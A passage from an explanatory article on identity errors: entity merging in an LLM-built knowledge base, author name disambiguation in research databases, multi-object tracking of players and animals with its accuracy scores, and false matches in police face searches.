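3. The program finds the five existing entries with the most similar labels. GPT-5-mini reads their descriptions and the new triple, then picks one of the five, answers "none of the above" or answers "unsure". If it picks one, the program adds the new name to that entry's aliases. If it is unsure, the object gets no identifier.
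4. If the answer is "none of the above", GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new entity, using the triple as a clue. From the triple about Amalric, it can tell that this Munich is a film.
5. The program then looks for existing entries with exactly the same label and retrieves those with the most similar descriptions. GPT-5-mini again either picks one or confirms that the entity is new.

The last step matters for very common labels. The database contains 309 entities called "Faculty of Law", so a search for the five most similar labels would easily miss the right entity.

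Handling many names at once can also create duplicates. If "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" both arrive before the city has an entry, neither check finds a match and the program creates two entries. To prevent this, the program groups waiting names that look alike and processes only the earliest in each group. The others wait for a later batch, when there should be an entry for them to match. Once the program has processed a name more than 50 times, it stops holding that name back. Building the database took 70 days and cost just under $7,000.

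### How often the decisions were right

The model used 2,316,275 different labels, which the program reduced to 1,592,185 entities. The program also kept apart 131,990 entities that share a label with at least one other entity.

For example, a version of the database that identified entities by name listed 365 members of the Eurozone. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, and the real number is 21. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining surplus to the difficulty of separating countries from their governments.

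They checked four samples of 100 decisions by hand:

| Decision | Correct | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Merging a mention into an entry with the same label | 98 | Two women called Eleonora Gonzaga |
| Merging a mention into an entry with a different label | 91 | GSettings, merged into dconf |
| Keeping two entries with the same label apart | 100 | None found |
| Leaving no duplicate under a similar label | 95 | Two entries for one square in Mexico City |

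The first error began with a triple that listed Eleonora Gonzaga as an influence on Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a duke of Urbino. This Eleonora was his mother, but the program matched her to a Holy Roman Empress of the same name who lived a century later. Comparing dates would have exposed the mistake, but the description of the empress contained no dates.

A wrong merge does less damage here than in the merged customer record. The program requests facts about the empress using her description, so her entry should still hold facts about her. The mistake is in the link from the duke's entry to hers, though his mother may end up without an entry. A wrong alias can cause more errors. GSettings is an interface that programs use to read and save settings, and dconf is a system that stores them. Once "GSettings" is recorded as an alias of dconf, the program may also link later mentions of GSettings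 to dconf's entry.

By the time the program had explored 500,000 entities, it had merged about 5.8 million mentions into existing entries, so even a 2% error rate would mean more than 100,000 wrong merges. The measured rates are rough because they come from samples of 100. Even a sample with no errors is compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. The figure of 95 covers only duplicates with similar labels, because the checkers examined the 20 most similar labels for each entity. They would have missed a pair like Arjuna and Savyasācī.

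Hu and colleagues tested the final check among exact namesakes by building a smaller database of 2.3 million triples without that check. They examined 100 mentions that belonged in an existing entry, and in 22 cases the entity had at least one duplicate elsewhere in the database. The full method did much better, at 5 in 100, but the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the check. The 22 cases come from a sample of mentions, which favours entities that come up often and so have had more chances to acquire duplicates. The 5 in 100 comes from a random sample of entities, and more than half of the entities in GPTKB 2.0 occur only once.

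The smaller database also had 5 wrong merges among 100 entities that should have had new entries. Hu and colleagues write that the final check could have caught these errors. It is hard to see how, because that check only receives names that GPT-5-mini has already classified as new.

### Choosing between wrong merges and duplicates

*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a tool that lets anyone build a smaller database of this kind, on a topic and from a language model of their choice. A slider controls how cautiously the tool merges entries. At the standard setting, the tool always gives the model that decides on merges the most similar existing entries. At a cautious setting, it gives the model only those whose labels are similar enough to the new name, for example at least 90% similar, or identical.

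On the topic of ancient Babylon, 87% of merges were correct at the cautious setting, compared with 73% at the standard one. But the database grew from an average of 662 entities to 1,104, partly because of duplicates and perhaps also because the cautious run collected more facts. Like any decision threshold, the setting trades one kind of error for another, in this case wrong merges for duplicates. Duplicates cost money because the program queries the model about each one separately.

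Across all test runs, 78% of merges were correct, well below the rates for GPTKB 2.0. This estimate is based on 61 decisions, so the true figure could be from 66% to 89%. The tests used smaller, open models, which may explain part of the gap. Most wrong merges joined closely related things. For example, the program merged "Sonnengott", German for "sun god", into the entry for Shamash, a particular sun god.

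Both systems record how they reached each decision. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a website where users can look up these records. For example, a user can open the entry for New York City and click on the alias "The Big Apple" to see the triple that led to the merge, [Emerald City, contrastsWith, The Big Apple], and the other entries the model considered. Someone who finds a wrong merge can therefore identify the triple that caused it and link that triple to another entry.

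The record lets a reader trace the program's decisions, such as how it came to link the duke to an empress, but it can't establish who his mother was, because the facts have no source beyond the model. The procedure also has no step for reconsidering old merges, so a person has to find the errors.

### Researchers with someone else's papers

Researchers have studied repair more in databases of scientific papers. A paper usually identifies its authors only by name, so the database needs a way to tell which papers by "J. Smith" are by the same person. Researchers call this *author name disambiguation*.

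OpenAlex is a large, free database of research. Its help page *Disambiguation* lists six kinds of evidence that its program uses to match papers to authors: names, co-authors, institutions, topics, citations and ORCID. ORCID is a system in which researchers register for an identifier and control the list of publications attached to it. In the help page's example, two similar names on papers about 19th-century ketchup production from one university belong to one author, while the J.J.J. Schmidt who writes about weasel migration is someone else.

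The program can merge several people into one profile or split one person's work across several. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) mentions a profile for "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications, which probably combines the work of many people. A review titled *OpenAlex* (2025) found the work of the Nobel Prize-winning economist Claudia Goldin spread over three profiles.

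Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, argues that wrong merges are harder to notice than duplicates. Sooner or later someone notices that a paper is missing from a profile, whereas a profile with another person's papers just looks fuller. The two birth years in the Michael Jordan biography exposed the error, but lists of publications contain few facts that can contradict each other, and many researchers do change fields, so papers on unrelated subjects may not look wrong. The consequences can be serious. Universities use such records in promotion decisions, and some programs search them for people who publish suspiciously often, so a merged profile could bring an honest researcher under suspicion.

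Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026), in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, also consider wrong merges worse, because they are harder to correct later. They propose measuring the two errors separately:

lumping error = average over the system's groups of (g − 1)/g

splitting error = average over the real authors of (p − 1)/p

Here g is the number of different authors in a group, and p is the number of groups that contain an author's papers. In the earlier example, a system sorted five records into {A1, A2, B1}, {A3} and {B2}. One of the three groups mixes two people, so the lumping error is (1/2 + 0 + 0)/3, or 1/6. Each person's records are split between two groups, so the splitting error is 1/2. The F1 of 0.29 for this result doesn't show that splitting was the more widespread problem. Counting pairs also gives prolific authors more weight. If a system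 merges one author's five papers with another's three, that single mistake creates 15 wrong pairs.

### Auditing profiles for merges

These measures require a correct answer for every paper, which nobody has for a whole database. Porter looked for signs of merging that can be found without those answers, and compared OpenAlex with Dimensions, another large research database. Porter works for Digital Science, which owns Dimensions, but published the code so that others can repeat the tests.

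One test for wrong merges uses publication counts. Merging two people can only add publications to a profile, while ordinary mistakes should leave some profiles with too many and others with too few. To test OpenAlex, Porter took researchers whose ORCID publication list exactly matched their Dimensions profile, treated that publication count as correct and compared it with the count in OpenAlex. Porter tested Dimensions the same way, using researchers whose ORCID list exactly matched their OpenAlex profile.

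Another test is to count the institutions listed in each profile. Few people work at more than a handful in a career, so a profile with over 40 probably combines several people. Porter also compared both databases with the records of 30 universities and research institutions, in which researchers or their colleagues had confirmed most of the publications.

| Measure | OpenAlex | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
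| Profiles with more publications than the agreed number | 39.2% | 12.9% |
| Profiles with fewer publications than the agreed number | 23.3% | 9.9% |
| Average surplus of publications | 3.99 | 0.24 |
| Profiles with more than 40 institutions | 137,947 | 4,166 |
| Researchers at the 30 institutions with more than one profile | 35.1% | 19.6% |
| Publications that the institutions' records confirm | 50.4% | 69.6% |

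OpenAlex does worse on every measure, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The publication counts come from different groups of people. The people OpenAlex gets exactly right may be easier to identify, which would help Dimensions in its test. Dimensions also uses ORCID lists to improve its profiles, according to Porter, so it should match those lists more often than a database that doesn't use them.

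The count of institutions has a different weakness. Porter removed papers whose records list every institution for every author. But the 2025 review of OpenAlex describes another error, in which the program assigns an author institutions from a paper's funding section, or even unrelated organisations. It reports that profiles with dozens of institutions are common, and that many of those institutions never had any connection with the author. These binding errors could push a profile past 40 institutions without any merge.

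The comparison with institutions' own records is more convincing because it doesn't rely on ORCID lists or counts of affiliations. OpenAlex had more split profiles than Dimensions at all 30 institutions. Even here, Dimensions may have an advantage, since researchers at some institutions can use their Dimensions profile to confirm publications automatically. An unconfirmed publication may also be genuine but missing from the institution's records. Porter calls for manually checking a sample to find out how many are wrong.

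Porter also estimated the work of checking each database's publications against the institutions' records. If administrators at the 30 institutions accepted everything from OpenAlex, checking it would take them about 47,500 working days. If they accepted a profile only when their own records confirmed at least half its publications, this would fall to about 15,400 days. For Dimensions, the figures are 19,900 and 10,200. In OpenAlex, this rule removes 58% of the unconfirmed publications and only 6% of the confirmed ones. The time estimates assume that investigating a doubtful publication takes five minutes, which no one has measured.

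### Finding the misplaced paper

An audit like Porter's can flag a suspicious profile, but someone still has to work out which papers to remove. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation*, look for disagreements between two databases. For example, the academic search site AMiner listed three papers under Quanquan Gu at the University of California, Los Angeles, but Microsoft Academic Graph, another database of papers, listed one of the three under Quanquan Gu at Zhejiang University. That paper is in a very different field from the other two, so AMiner had probably merged two people. The two databases disagree about roughly 10% of assignments of papers to authors.

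A disagreement doesn't show which database is wrong. The researchers' system, CrossND, starts by measuring how far the two profiles overlap:

overlap = the smaller of (shared papers / papers in profile 1) and (shared papers / papers in profile 2)

If one profile has 40 papers, the other has 50 and they share 35, the overlap is the smaller of 35/40 and 35/50, which is 0.7. CrossND treats profiles with an overlap above 0.5 as consistent. It then applies the rule that the paper belongs to profile 1 if it belongs to profile 2 and both profiles represent the same person. In the basic form of this rule, confidence in the conclusion should be at least the sum of the confidences in the two conditions, minus 1. If those are 0.9 and 0.8, confidence in the conclusion should be at least 0.7.

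CrossND counts an overlap of 0.5 or less against profile 1, on the assumption that at least one database has the wrong author for the paper. This assumption can fail if a database has split one person's papers between two profiles. Suppose one database has all 50 of a researcher's papers in one profile, while the other has put five of them in a separate profile. For those five papers the overlap is only 0.1, although neither database has assigned them to the wrong person. This may be one reason overlap alone did no better than guessing on one of the two test collections.

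CrossND therefore also considers what the papers are about. GPT-5 removes from each profile the papers that look out of place, then scores how well each paper fits both profiles. The researchers used these scores and the rules to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which makes the final judgement.

About one in seven assignments in the tests was wrong. CrossND separated wrong assignments from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.82 on one collection and 0.87 on the other, compared with 0.62 and 0.77 for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. On papers from 2024 to 2026, with Google Scholar as the second database, the AUROC was only 0.71. CrossND is accurate enough to help choose which papers a person should check first, but not to correct assignments automatically.

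Removing the second database lowered the AUROC of one version of the system only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.80 on the first collection and from 0.88 to 0.86 on the second. The database helped more with placing wrong assignments near the top of the list, which matters most to someone with limited time. It is not reliable enough to use alone, since GPT-5 did no better than guessing on the first collection when it saw only that database's profiles.

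In practice, people make the final decision. A tool based on CrossND shows reviewers the two profiles side by side, with the scores. With it, experienced reviewers found 1,061 errors in 2,154 assignments, and 47% more errors per author than with the previous system. Reviewers would concentrate on doubtful cases, so these figures don't show that half of AMiner's assignments are wrong.

### What a repair needs

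A second source is most useful when it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. An official staff register may be better than another database of papers, because it isn't built by guessing people's identities from names on papers. Tuccari, Giammei and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, matched Italy's register of academics to author profiles in the database Scopus. Their 606 test cases were deliberately hard, and included people with the same name who worked in related fields at the same university. A method that combined a language model with networks of co-authors and citations reached an F1 of 96.7%. However, it matches people to whole profiles, so it wouldn't detect an individual paper in the wrong profile.

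OpenAlex has used ORCID as a second source, with mixed results. It split about 3.2 million wrongly merged profiles by looking for conflicting ORCID data, according to its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026). But ORCID data is right only about 95% of the time. Earlier versions of the program treated it as always correct, and the errors in the remaining 5% "metastasized". OpenAlex's *recent bugs in name disambiguation* explains that matching a paper to one author means taking it away from another, so one mistake leads to more. Demes's *Author profiles update* (2024) reports that OpenAlex had to remove at least 5 million wrong name variants that had entered its profiles through ORCID.

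The program now keeps ORCID data more strictly separate from other evidence. Recording this provenance lets a database find and remove links that came from ORCID if they turn out to be wrong. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) merges OpenAlex profiles that share an ORCID identifier, after its developers found one researcher, Lijun Sun, split into five profiles. It warns that OpenAlex sometimes attaches the wrong ORCID identifier to a profile.

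A correction also needs a stable identifier. In July 2023 OpenAlex replaced its matching system and gave every author a new identifier, so any correction stored under an old identifier had to be translated to the new one. Porter warns that when a program processes its data again, it can overwrite corrections, and an identifier can come to refer to a different person. Porter recommends correcting the ORCID record or the university's own record, from which other databases can copy. This advice suits Porter's employer, Digital Science, which sells software for university records, but the risk of overwriting is real for any database that a program rebuilds.

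GPTKB 2.0 has identifiers and a record of its merges, but no second source to check entries against. The public database Wikidata could serve as one for many entries, but 36.8% of a sample of 1,000 GPTKB 2.0 entities were not in it. Most of those missing entities came up only once while the program was collecting facts, so there may be little else to compare their entries with.

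## Following players and animals through a video

A program that follows footballers through a match gives each player an ID number, but it has to work out again in every frame which player is which. Researchers call this *multi-object tracking*. The program only has to keep the same ID number on each player and, unlike one that searches a gallery of faces, doesn't need their names. When a player's ID number changes, the tracker has made an *identity switch*.

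### From boxes to tracks

A *track* is the series of positions that the program has assigned to one object so far. Adžemović (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*, describes how a simple and influential tracker called SORT extends its tracks with each new frame:

1. A detector, which is a neural network trained to find objects, draws a box around every player.
2. A motion model predicts where each track's next box should be, assuming that the player keeps moving at the same speed in the same direction.
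3. The tracker compares each predicted box with each detected one. It divides the area that the two boxes share by the total area they cover, a measure called *intersection over union*.
4. It assigns detections to tracks one to one so that the total overlap is as large as possible, ruling out pairs that overlap too little.
5. A detection without a track can start a new one if it keeps appearing for a few frames. A track without a detection ends, either at once or after a waiting period in case the player reappears.

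Deep SORT, a later version of SORT, also compares appearance. A second network turns the image inside each box into a list of numbers, and the tracker measures how similar that list is to the lists stored for each track.

Because the assignment is one to one, the evidence about one player affects the decision about another. Suppose track 1 has a similarity of 0.8 to detection A and 0.7 to detection B, while track 2 has 0.7 to A and 0.1 to B. Track 1 matches A best, but pairing them would leave B for track 2, for a total similarity of 0.9. The tracker instead gives B to track 1 and A to track 2, for a total of 1.4. This usually helps, but a mistake about one player can force a mistake about another.

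### Why crossings cause switches

When two players cross, position and appearance both become less useful for telling them apart. Their boxes overlap, so either detection fits either predicted position. Each box also contains part of the other player, so the appearance network's output mixes features of both. If they wear the same kit, appearance doesn't help much even before they cross.

If one player disappears behind the other, the tracker has to rely on its prediction, and small errors in the estimated speed add up with every frame. A player who turns while hidden reappears away from the predicted position. The motion model suits pedestrians, who mostly walk in straight lines, better than dancers and athletes. Adžemović describes two collections of test videos, DanceTrack and SportsMOT, that combine irregular movement with people who look alike.

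Animals can be even harder to track. Henrich, Post and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions*, tested trackers on videos of up to 26 pigs, which climb over each other and lie in piles. In one tracker, MOTRv2, the track of a hidden pig often jumped to the pig in front, so two tracks followed one animal. In the next frames, both tracks often vanished, although the pigs were in plain view. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to suppress duplicate tracks and so suppressed both.

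### Three scores for one swap

Suppose a video shows two players for 100 frames. The tracker detects both perfectly in every frame, but after frame 60 their tracks swap and stay swapped. How good is the result?

The oldest of the three common scores is *MOTA* (multi-object tracking accuracy):

MOTA = 1 − (missed detections + false detections + identity switches) / (number of true positions)

There are 200 true positions, two for each frame. The tracker missed none of them and reported no false ones, but it changed each player's number once, so MOTA is 1 − 2/200, or 0.99.

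*IDF1* pairs each player with one track for the whole video, choosing the pairs that give the best score. It then counts the detections that agree with this pairing (IDTP), the true positions that the paired track doesn't cover (IDFN) and the tracker's detections that don't belong to the paired player (IDFP):

IDF1 = IDTP / (IDTP + ½ IDFN + ½ IDFP)

The best pairing here is the one that holds in the first 60 frames. Under it, 120 detections count as correct, with 80 false positives and 80 false negatives. IDF1 gives each error half weight, so the score is 120/(120 + 40 + 40), or 0.60.

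Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, proposed a score that rates detection and identity separately and then combines them. Detection accuracy, DetA, is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct, missed and false ones. For identity, each correct detection c gets a score of its own:

A(c) = TPA / (TPA + FNA + FPA)

TPA is the number of frames in which the player is matched to the same track as in c. FNA is the number of other frames containing the player, and FPA is the number of other frames containing the track. Association accuracy, AssA, is the average of A(c) over all c, and HOTA = √(DetA × AssA).

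For a detection in the first 60 frames, the player and the track coincide 60 times. The player has 40 frames under the other number, and the track has 40 frames on the other player, so A(c) is 60/140, or 0.43. For a detection in the last 40 frames it is 40/160, or 0.25. The average is 0.6 × 0.43 + 0.4 × 0.25, or about 0.36. Since DetA is 1, HOTA is √0.36, or 0.60. (With real detections, which never line up exactly, HOTA is an average over 19 requirements for how closely a box must fit.)

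The table compares this swap with two other things that could happen after frame 60.

| After frame 60 | MOTA | IDF1 | AssA | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tracks swap for good | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| The tracks swap, then swap back after frame 80 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Each player gets a new track | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

MOTA doesn't measure how long an error lasts. It would be 0.99 whether the tracks swapped after frame 2 or frame 60. It falls if the tracker later corrects the swap, because changing both tracks back to the right numbers counts as two more switches. Luiten and colleagues argue that this discourages research on trackers that correct themselves. The score also depends mostly on detection. For the ten best trackers on a standard set of pedestrian videos in April 2020, missed and false detections lowered the score on average about 100 times as much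 as identity switches did.

MOTA can even give no penalty for a merge error. If one player is visible only in the first frame and another only in the second, a tracker that treats them as one person gets a perfect 1.0. A tracker that splits a single player, visible in both frames, into two tracks gets 0.5.

IDF1 does take duration into account, but it doesn't show what happens outside the best pairing. It gives 0.60 both when the tracks swap and when each player gets a new track, although new tracks only split each player in two, while a swap also leaves parts of both players in each track. HOTA is higher for the new tracks because they don't mix the players. Of its two components, *association recall*, which falls when a tracker splits an object, is 0.52 in both cases, while *association precision*, which falls when a track covers several objects, is 0.52 after the swap and 1 with the new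 tracks.

HOTA has blind spots too. If the 40 wrong frames were scattered singly through the video, the ID numbers would flicker constantly, but HOTA and IDF1 would still be 0.60. MOTA would fall to 0.20. HOTA also rates a detection in frame 1 partly by what happens after frame 60, which makes little sense for a robot that had to act on frame 1 before seeing the later frames. Luiten and colleagues offer variants of the score for both problems. A HOTA of 0.60 could equally come from mediocre detection and mediocre association, so AssA is worth reading alongside it.

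### Pigs: many switches, good tracks

Counting switches and measuring identity can rank trackers differently. On the pig videos, a tracker called BoT-SORT made 165 switches and reached an AssA of 87.4 (published scores are usually multiplied by 100). MOTIP, after training on extra videos, made 1,086 switches but reached an AssA of 87.9, so most of its errors must have been brief. According to Henrich and colleagues, MOTIP often gave two pigs the same number, even in easy scenes, and the pig identified with less certainty then usually received a new one.

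Better detection would remove many identity errors. When Henrich and colleagues gave BoT-SORT perfect bounding boxes, its AssA rose to 98.0. They doubt a real detector could match this when pigs are almost entirely hidden or blurred. But the result suggests that the pigs' similar looks alone are not the main obstacle for these trackers, at least with a couple of dozen pigs filmed from above.

### Bees: removing what they have in common

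Bees leave less to work with. The BEE24 videos show dozens of them, with nearly identical stripes, for up to 5,000 frames. Qin, Cao and Yao (2026), in *VLA-ReID*, changed how a tracker called TrackTrack compares their appearance. A network estimates a direction B that represents what all the bees in a frame have in common, such as their shape and the lighting. The tracker then removes that part from each appearance list x:

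new x = x − α(x·B)B, rescaled to length 1

Here x·B measures how much of x lies along B, and α contains learned weights between 0 and 1 that control how much of that part to remove.

Suppose two bees have the lists (0.98, 0.20) and (0.98, −0.20), and B is (1, 0). The similarity of the lists is 0.98 × 0.98 − 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. Setting α to 1 reduces the first number in each list to 0. Rescaling then gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1, the minimum. Actual lists have 2,048 numbers, and the subtraction leaves noise as well as real differences between bees.

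The researchers also trained the appearance network on the choice it has to make during tracking, which is to match all the tracks with all the bees in a frame. The two changes had different effects:

| Version | Switches | AssA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackTrack | 606 | 45.9 | 64.1 | 48.1 |
| With the new training | 466 | 44.4 | 63.1 | 48.4 |
| With the new training and the subtraction | 437 | 46.6 | 64.9 | 49.2 |

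The new training accounts for most of the drop in identity switches, but on its own it made identity less accurate over whole tracks. Adding the subtraction more than made up for that loss. The full version ranked the right bee first among the candidates 88.2% of the time, up from 86.6%. These are modest gains on one set of videos, and an AssA below 50 means the tracker still loses most bees' identities for long stretches.

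### How a tracker entrenches its own error

A player's appearance changes with the light and the angle, so a tracker has to keep updating what it has stored. Many trackers use a moving average. In the version that Qin and colleagues describe, a track's stored appearance g changes after every match with a detection z:

new g = βg + (1 − β)z, rescaled to length 1

β = 0.95 + 0.05(1 − s)

Here, s is the detector's confidence, from 0 to 1. At full confidence, β is 0.95, so each frame contributes 5% of the new average.

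If the tracks swap, every update comes from the wrong player. Leaving aside the rescaling, the original player's share of the memory after n frames is 0.95ⁿ. It drops below half after 14 frames, about half a second at 30 frames a second, and below 5% after 60 frames. By then the wrong player matches the stored appearance better than the right one does, so comparing both players with it would confirm the mistake. The name "Turnip" in Evans's story comes to refer to the newcomer in the same way.

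The formula offers some protection, because detectors tend to be less confident about partly hidden objects and a lower s slows the updates. At a confidence of 0.5, each frame contributes 2.5%. But once the players separate, the wrong player is in full view, so the updates speed up again.

An average also can't be separated later into the views that went into it. Deep SORT instead stores separate views of each player, so a program that knew when the swap happened could delete the views stored after it. But Deep SORT judges a detection by the most similar stored view, so a single view of the wrong player may be enough for it to give that player the wrong identity again.

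### Checking assignments after an overlap

In *FC-Track*, Ju, Zhao and Namiki (2026) tried to stop this process early. Their method, also built on TrackTrack, stops updating a player's stored appearance when another player's box covers more than 30% of that player's box. This preserves a clean description from before the overlap. If the coverage reaches 80%, the method checks the assignment in the next frame by comparing the detection with both players' stored appearances. It moves the detection to the other track only if the detection looks very unlike its current track and clearly more like the other.

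The researchers also measured how many frames in a row a tracker keeps a wrong identity before it recovers or the track ends, which the usual scores leave out. The table gives their results on pedestrian videos. The last two columns follow from the others. The number of long errors is the published share multiplied by the number of switches, and the total is the mean multiplied by the number of switches.

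| Tracker | Switches | Mean duration (frames) | Median duration (frames) | Errors longer than 10 frames | Total frames in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 201 | 33.04 | 11 | 101 | 6,641 |
| BoT-SORT | 199 | 32.89 | 5 | 77 | 6,545 |
| TrackTrack | 236 | 22.88 | 5 | 87 | 5,400 |
| FC-Track | 308 | 18.33 | 3 | 91 | 5,646 |

Ju and colleagues report that the mean duration fell from 33.04 frames in earlier trackers to 18.33 with FC-Track. The 33.04 figure is for ByteTrack, however. TrackTrack, the tracker that FC-Track modifies, had a mean of 22.88 frames.

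Even that improvement is doubtful, because the number of switches rose from 236 to 308. Extra short errors lower the mean and the median without shortening any of the old ones. The number of long errors rose from 87 to 91, and the total time in error did not fall. The averages would be about the same if FC-Track had left all of TrackTrack's errors unchanged and added 72 new ones of three or four frames each.

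Another measure, the number of detections counted as correct under IDF1, is slightly more favourable. It rose from 42,144 to 42,305, or 0.4%. On the separate test videos, HOTA went from 66.94 to 66.95. The method may well correct some swaps, but these figures don't show that it reduces lasting errors. Measuring how long errors last is still useful if papers report the number of long errors along with the averages.

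### Warning signs before a switch

Some newer trackers use a single network for most of the tracking. For each player, the network keeps a list of numbers called a *track query*, which it uses to find the player in each new frame and then updates from that frame. *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (Inoue, Sato and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to these queries in the three frames before an identity switch.

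Before a switch, the queries changed much more abruptly than usual. In one tracker, the average change from one frame to the next on dance videos was 2.9 before a switch and 1.2 at other times. On sports videos, it was 4.6 before a switch and 1.5 at other times. The size of the change distinguished the moments before a switch from other times with an AUROC of 0.835 for dance and 0.892 for sports, where 0.5 is guessing. A second tracker gave similar results.

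A large change can also be correct, for example when a dancer spins round, so the researchers also checked the direction of the change. Before a switch, a player's query tended to move towards other players' queries, as expected if the network were mixing in features of someone nearby. In at least 98% of cases where the track that later took over the player already existed, it was one of the five tracks whose boxes overlapped the player's box most.

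Their correction removes part of this movement. For each overlapping player j, it finds the direction u_j from the current player's query to j's and measures how far the update d goes in that direction. It adds up these parts, giving more weight to players who overlap more, and subtracts the result from d, up to a limit. Suppose d is (3, 4) and the only overlapping player lies in the direction (1, 0), so the part of d that points towards that player is (3, 0). The length of d is 5. If the correction is limited to 15% of that length, it can subtract only 0.75, and the update becomes (2.25, 4).

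The method requires no retraining and slows the trackers by about 1%. Across nine combinations of tracker and dataset, it raised HOTA by an average of 0.38 points, AssA by 0.48 and IDF1 by 0.49. HOTA and AssA improved in all nine. On the ten validation videos where each tracker's identity performance was weakest relative to its detection performance, HOTA rose by an average of 1.37 points.

The gains are small, but a control experiment suggests that they come from pushing the queries away from the other players. When the researchers pushed the queries towards the other players instead, HOTA fell by an average of 0.91 points. Changes of the same size in random directions made almost no difference on average. However, the best strength for the correction varies. On six of the combinations, the average gain dropped from 0.38 to 0.15 when the researchers chose the settings on the other dataset.

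The number of switches fell in eight of the nine combinations. In the other, it rose from 1,936 to 1,995 even though HOTA, AssA and IDF1 all improved, so the switch count alone would again have been misleading.

Inoue and colleagues' method adjusts every continuing track that overlaps another and has moved towards it, whether or not a switch is coming. It doesn't use the abrupt changes to predict switches. An alarm that did would be harder to build, because switches are rare compared with ordinary frames. Even with an AUROC of 0.89, many of its warnings would probably be false alarms caused by players who had only turned or sped up. The correction doesn't help when a player's track has already ended.

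### Repairing the frames already labelled

A tracker that recovers after frame 80 has the right numbers from then on, but its numbers for frames 61 to 80 are still wrong. If another program has been adding up how far each player runs, it has credited 20 frames of each player's running to the other. It can correct the totals only if it has a record of when the swap began and has kept the positions for each frame.

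Ju and colleagues note that most live trackers treat an assignment as final. Methods that process a video after it has ended can revise earlier assignments because they can also use what happens after a crossing. Processing the video afterwards is enough for match statistics, but a farmer who wants to separate a pig that bites other pigs' tails needs the right number while the pig is still in the pen.

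## Face searches that pick the wrong person

A police face search compares one photo of an unknown person, the *probe*, with a *gallery* that may hold millions of photos of known people, far more than the few dozen pigs or bees a tracker has to tell apart. If the police accept a wrong match, they make a merge error, and a stranger who looks like the person in the probe may go to jail.

### From a photo to a ranked list

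A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers called a vector. Its developers train it on many photos of many people, adjusting the weights until photos of the same person produce similar vectors and photos of different people don't. The trained network also works on faces that weren't in its training data, so a police force can add someone to the gallery just by storing one more vector.

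The software computes the probe's vector, gives every photo in the gallery a similarity score and returns those with the highest scores. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit over the arrest of Robert Dillon, a Florida man, notes that this list can contain hundreds of faces, and that the right one may be far down or missing.

Suppose each vector had only two numbers. The probe shows Ann and has the vector (0.6, 0.8), while the gallery holds another photo of Ann (0.8, 0.6), one of Beth (0, 1) and one of Carol (1, 0). Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives scores of 0.96 for Ann, 0.80 for Beth and 0.60 for Carol. If Ann's photo weren't in the gallery, Beth would come first, because a ranking always puts someone first. With a decision threshold of 0.90, the software would return Ann if her photo were in the gallery and "no match" if it weren't.

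Beth's score of 0.80 measures how close two vectors are, on a scale that differs between products, so it doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the probe shows her.

### One comparison and a million

A phone that checks its owner's face makes a *one-to-one* comparison. In the one-to-one test run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the default threshold lets two different people match once in a million comparisons, according to the trade news site Biometric Update. At that threshold, a mid-ranking program from the company Iris ID did best on border photos, where it failed to match 1.08% of pairs that showed the same person.

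One in a million is a tiny risk if a thief tries to unlock one phone. But a *one-to-many* search repeats the comparison for everyone in the gallery. If the person sought isn't there, each comparison has a false match rate p, and the N comparisons are independent, then:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at one in a million and a gallery of a million people, this is 1 − 0.368, or about 63%.

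| People in the gallery | Average number of false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 12,000,000 | 12 | more than 99.99% |

The chance that a given match is wrong can be much higher than the false match rate, though people easily confuse the two. Suppose the false match rate is one in a million comparisons, the culprit is in the gallery of a million in half of all searches, and the software always finds a culprit who is there. A hundred searches then produce about 50 correct matches and 100 false ones, so only a third of the matches are right. To bring the chance of a false match down to 1% per search, the false match rate would have to fall to about one in 100 million comparisons. A threshold that strict would also miss more culprits.

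Real comparisons aren't independent or equally likely to produce a false match. A gallery may include the culprit's brother or identical twin. The one-in-a-million rate is also an average over pairs of people, many of whom differ in sex, age or ethnic origin. Suppose 100,000 people in the gallery resemble the culprit in all three respects, and every false match comes from this group. If a search produces one false match on average, each of them has a one in 100,000 chance of matching, ten times the stated rate. The risk is higher still for a group whose faces the network is bad at telling apart.

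A poor probe can affect every comparison in a search. Suppose nine probes in ten produce no false matches and the tenth, a blurred one, produces ten. The average is still one per search, but only 10% of searches produce a false match, whereas the simple formula gives 63%. The formula can therefore overstate how many searches produce a false match and understate how many false matches a bad photo produces. Storing several photos of each person has a similar effect, because when one of a lookalike's photos matches, the others tend to match too.

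### How well the best programs do

For one-to-many searches, NIST measures how often a program misses a person who is in the gallery and how often it returns a match for someone who isn't. In the July 2024 results, a program from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people who were in the gallery, at a fixed rate of false positives, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026, the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest round. It reported first place in every mugshot test, including one with a gallery of 12 million people, and more than 40% fewer errors on visa photos than its 2025 entry, according to ID Tech's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

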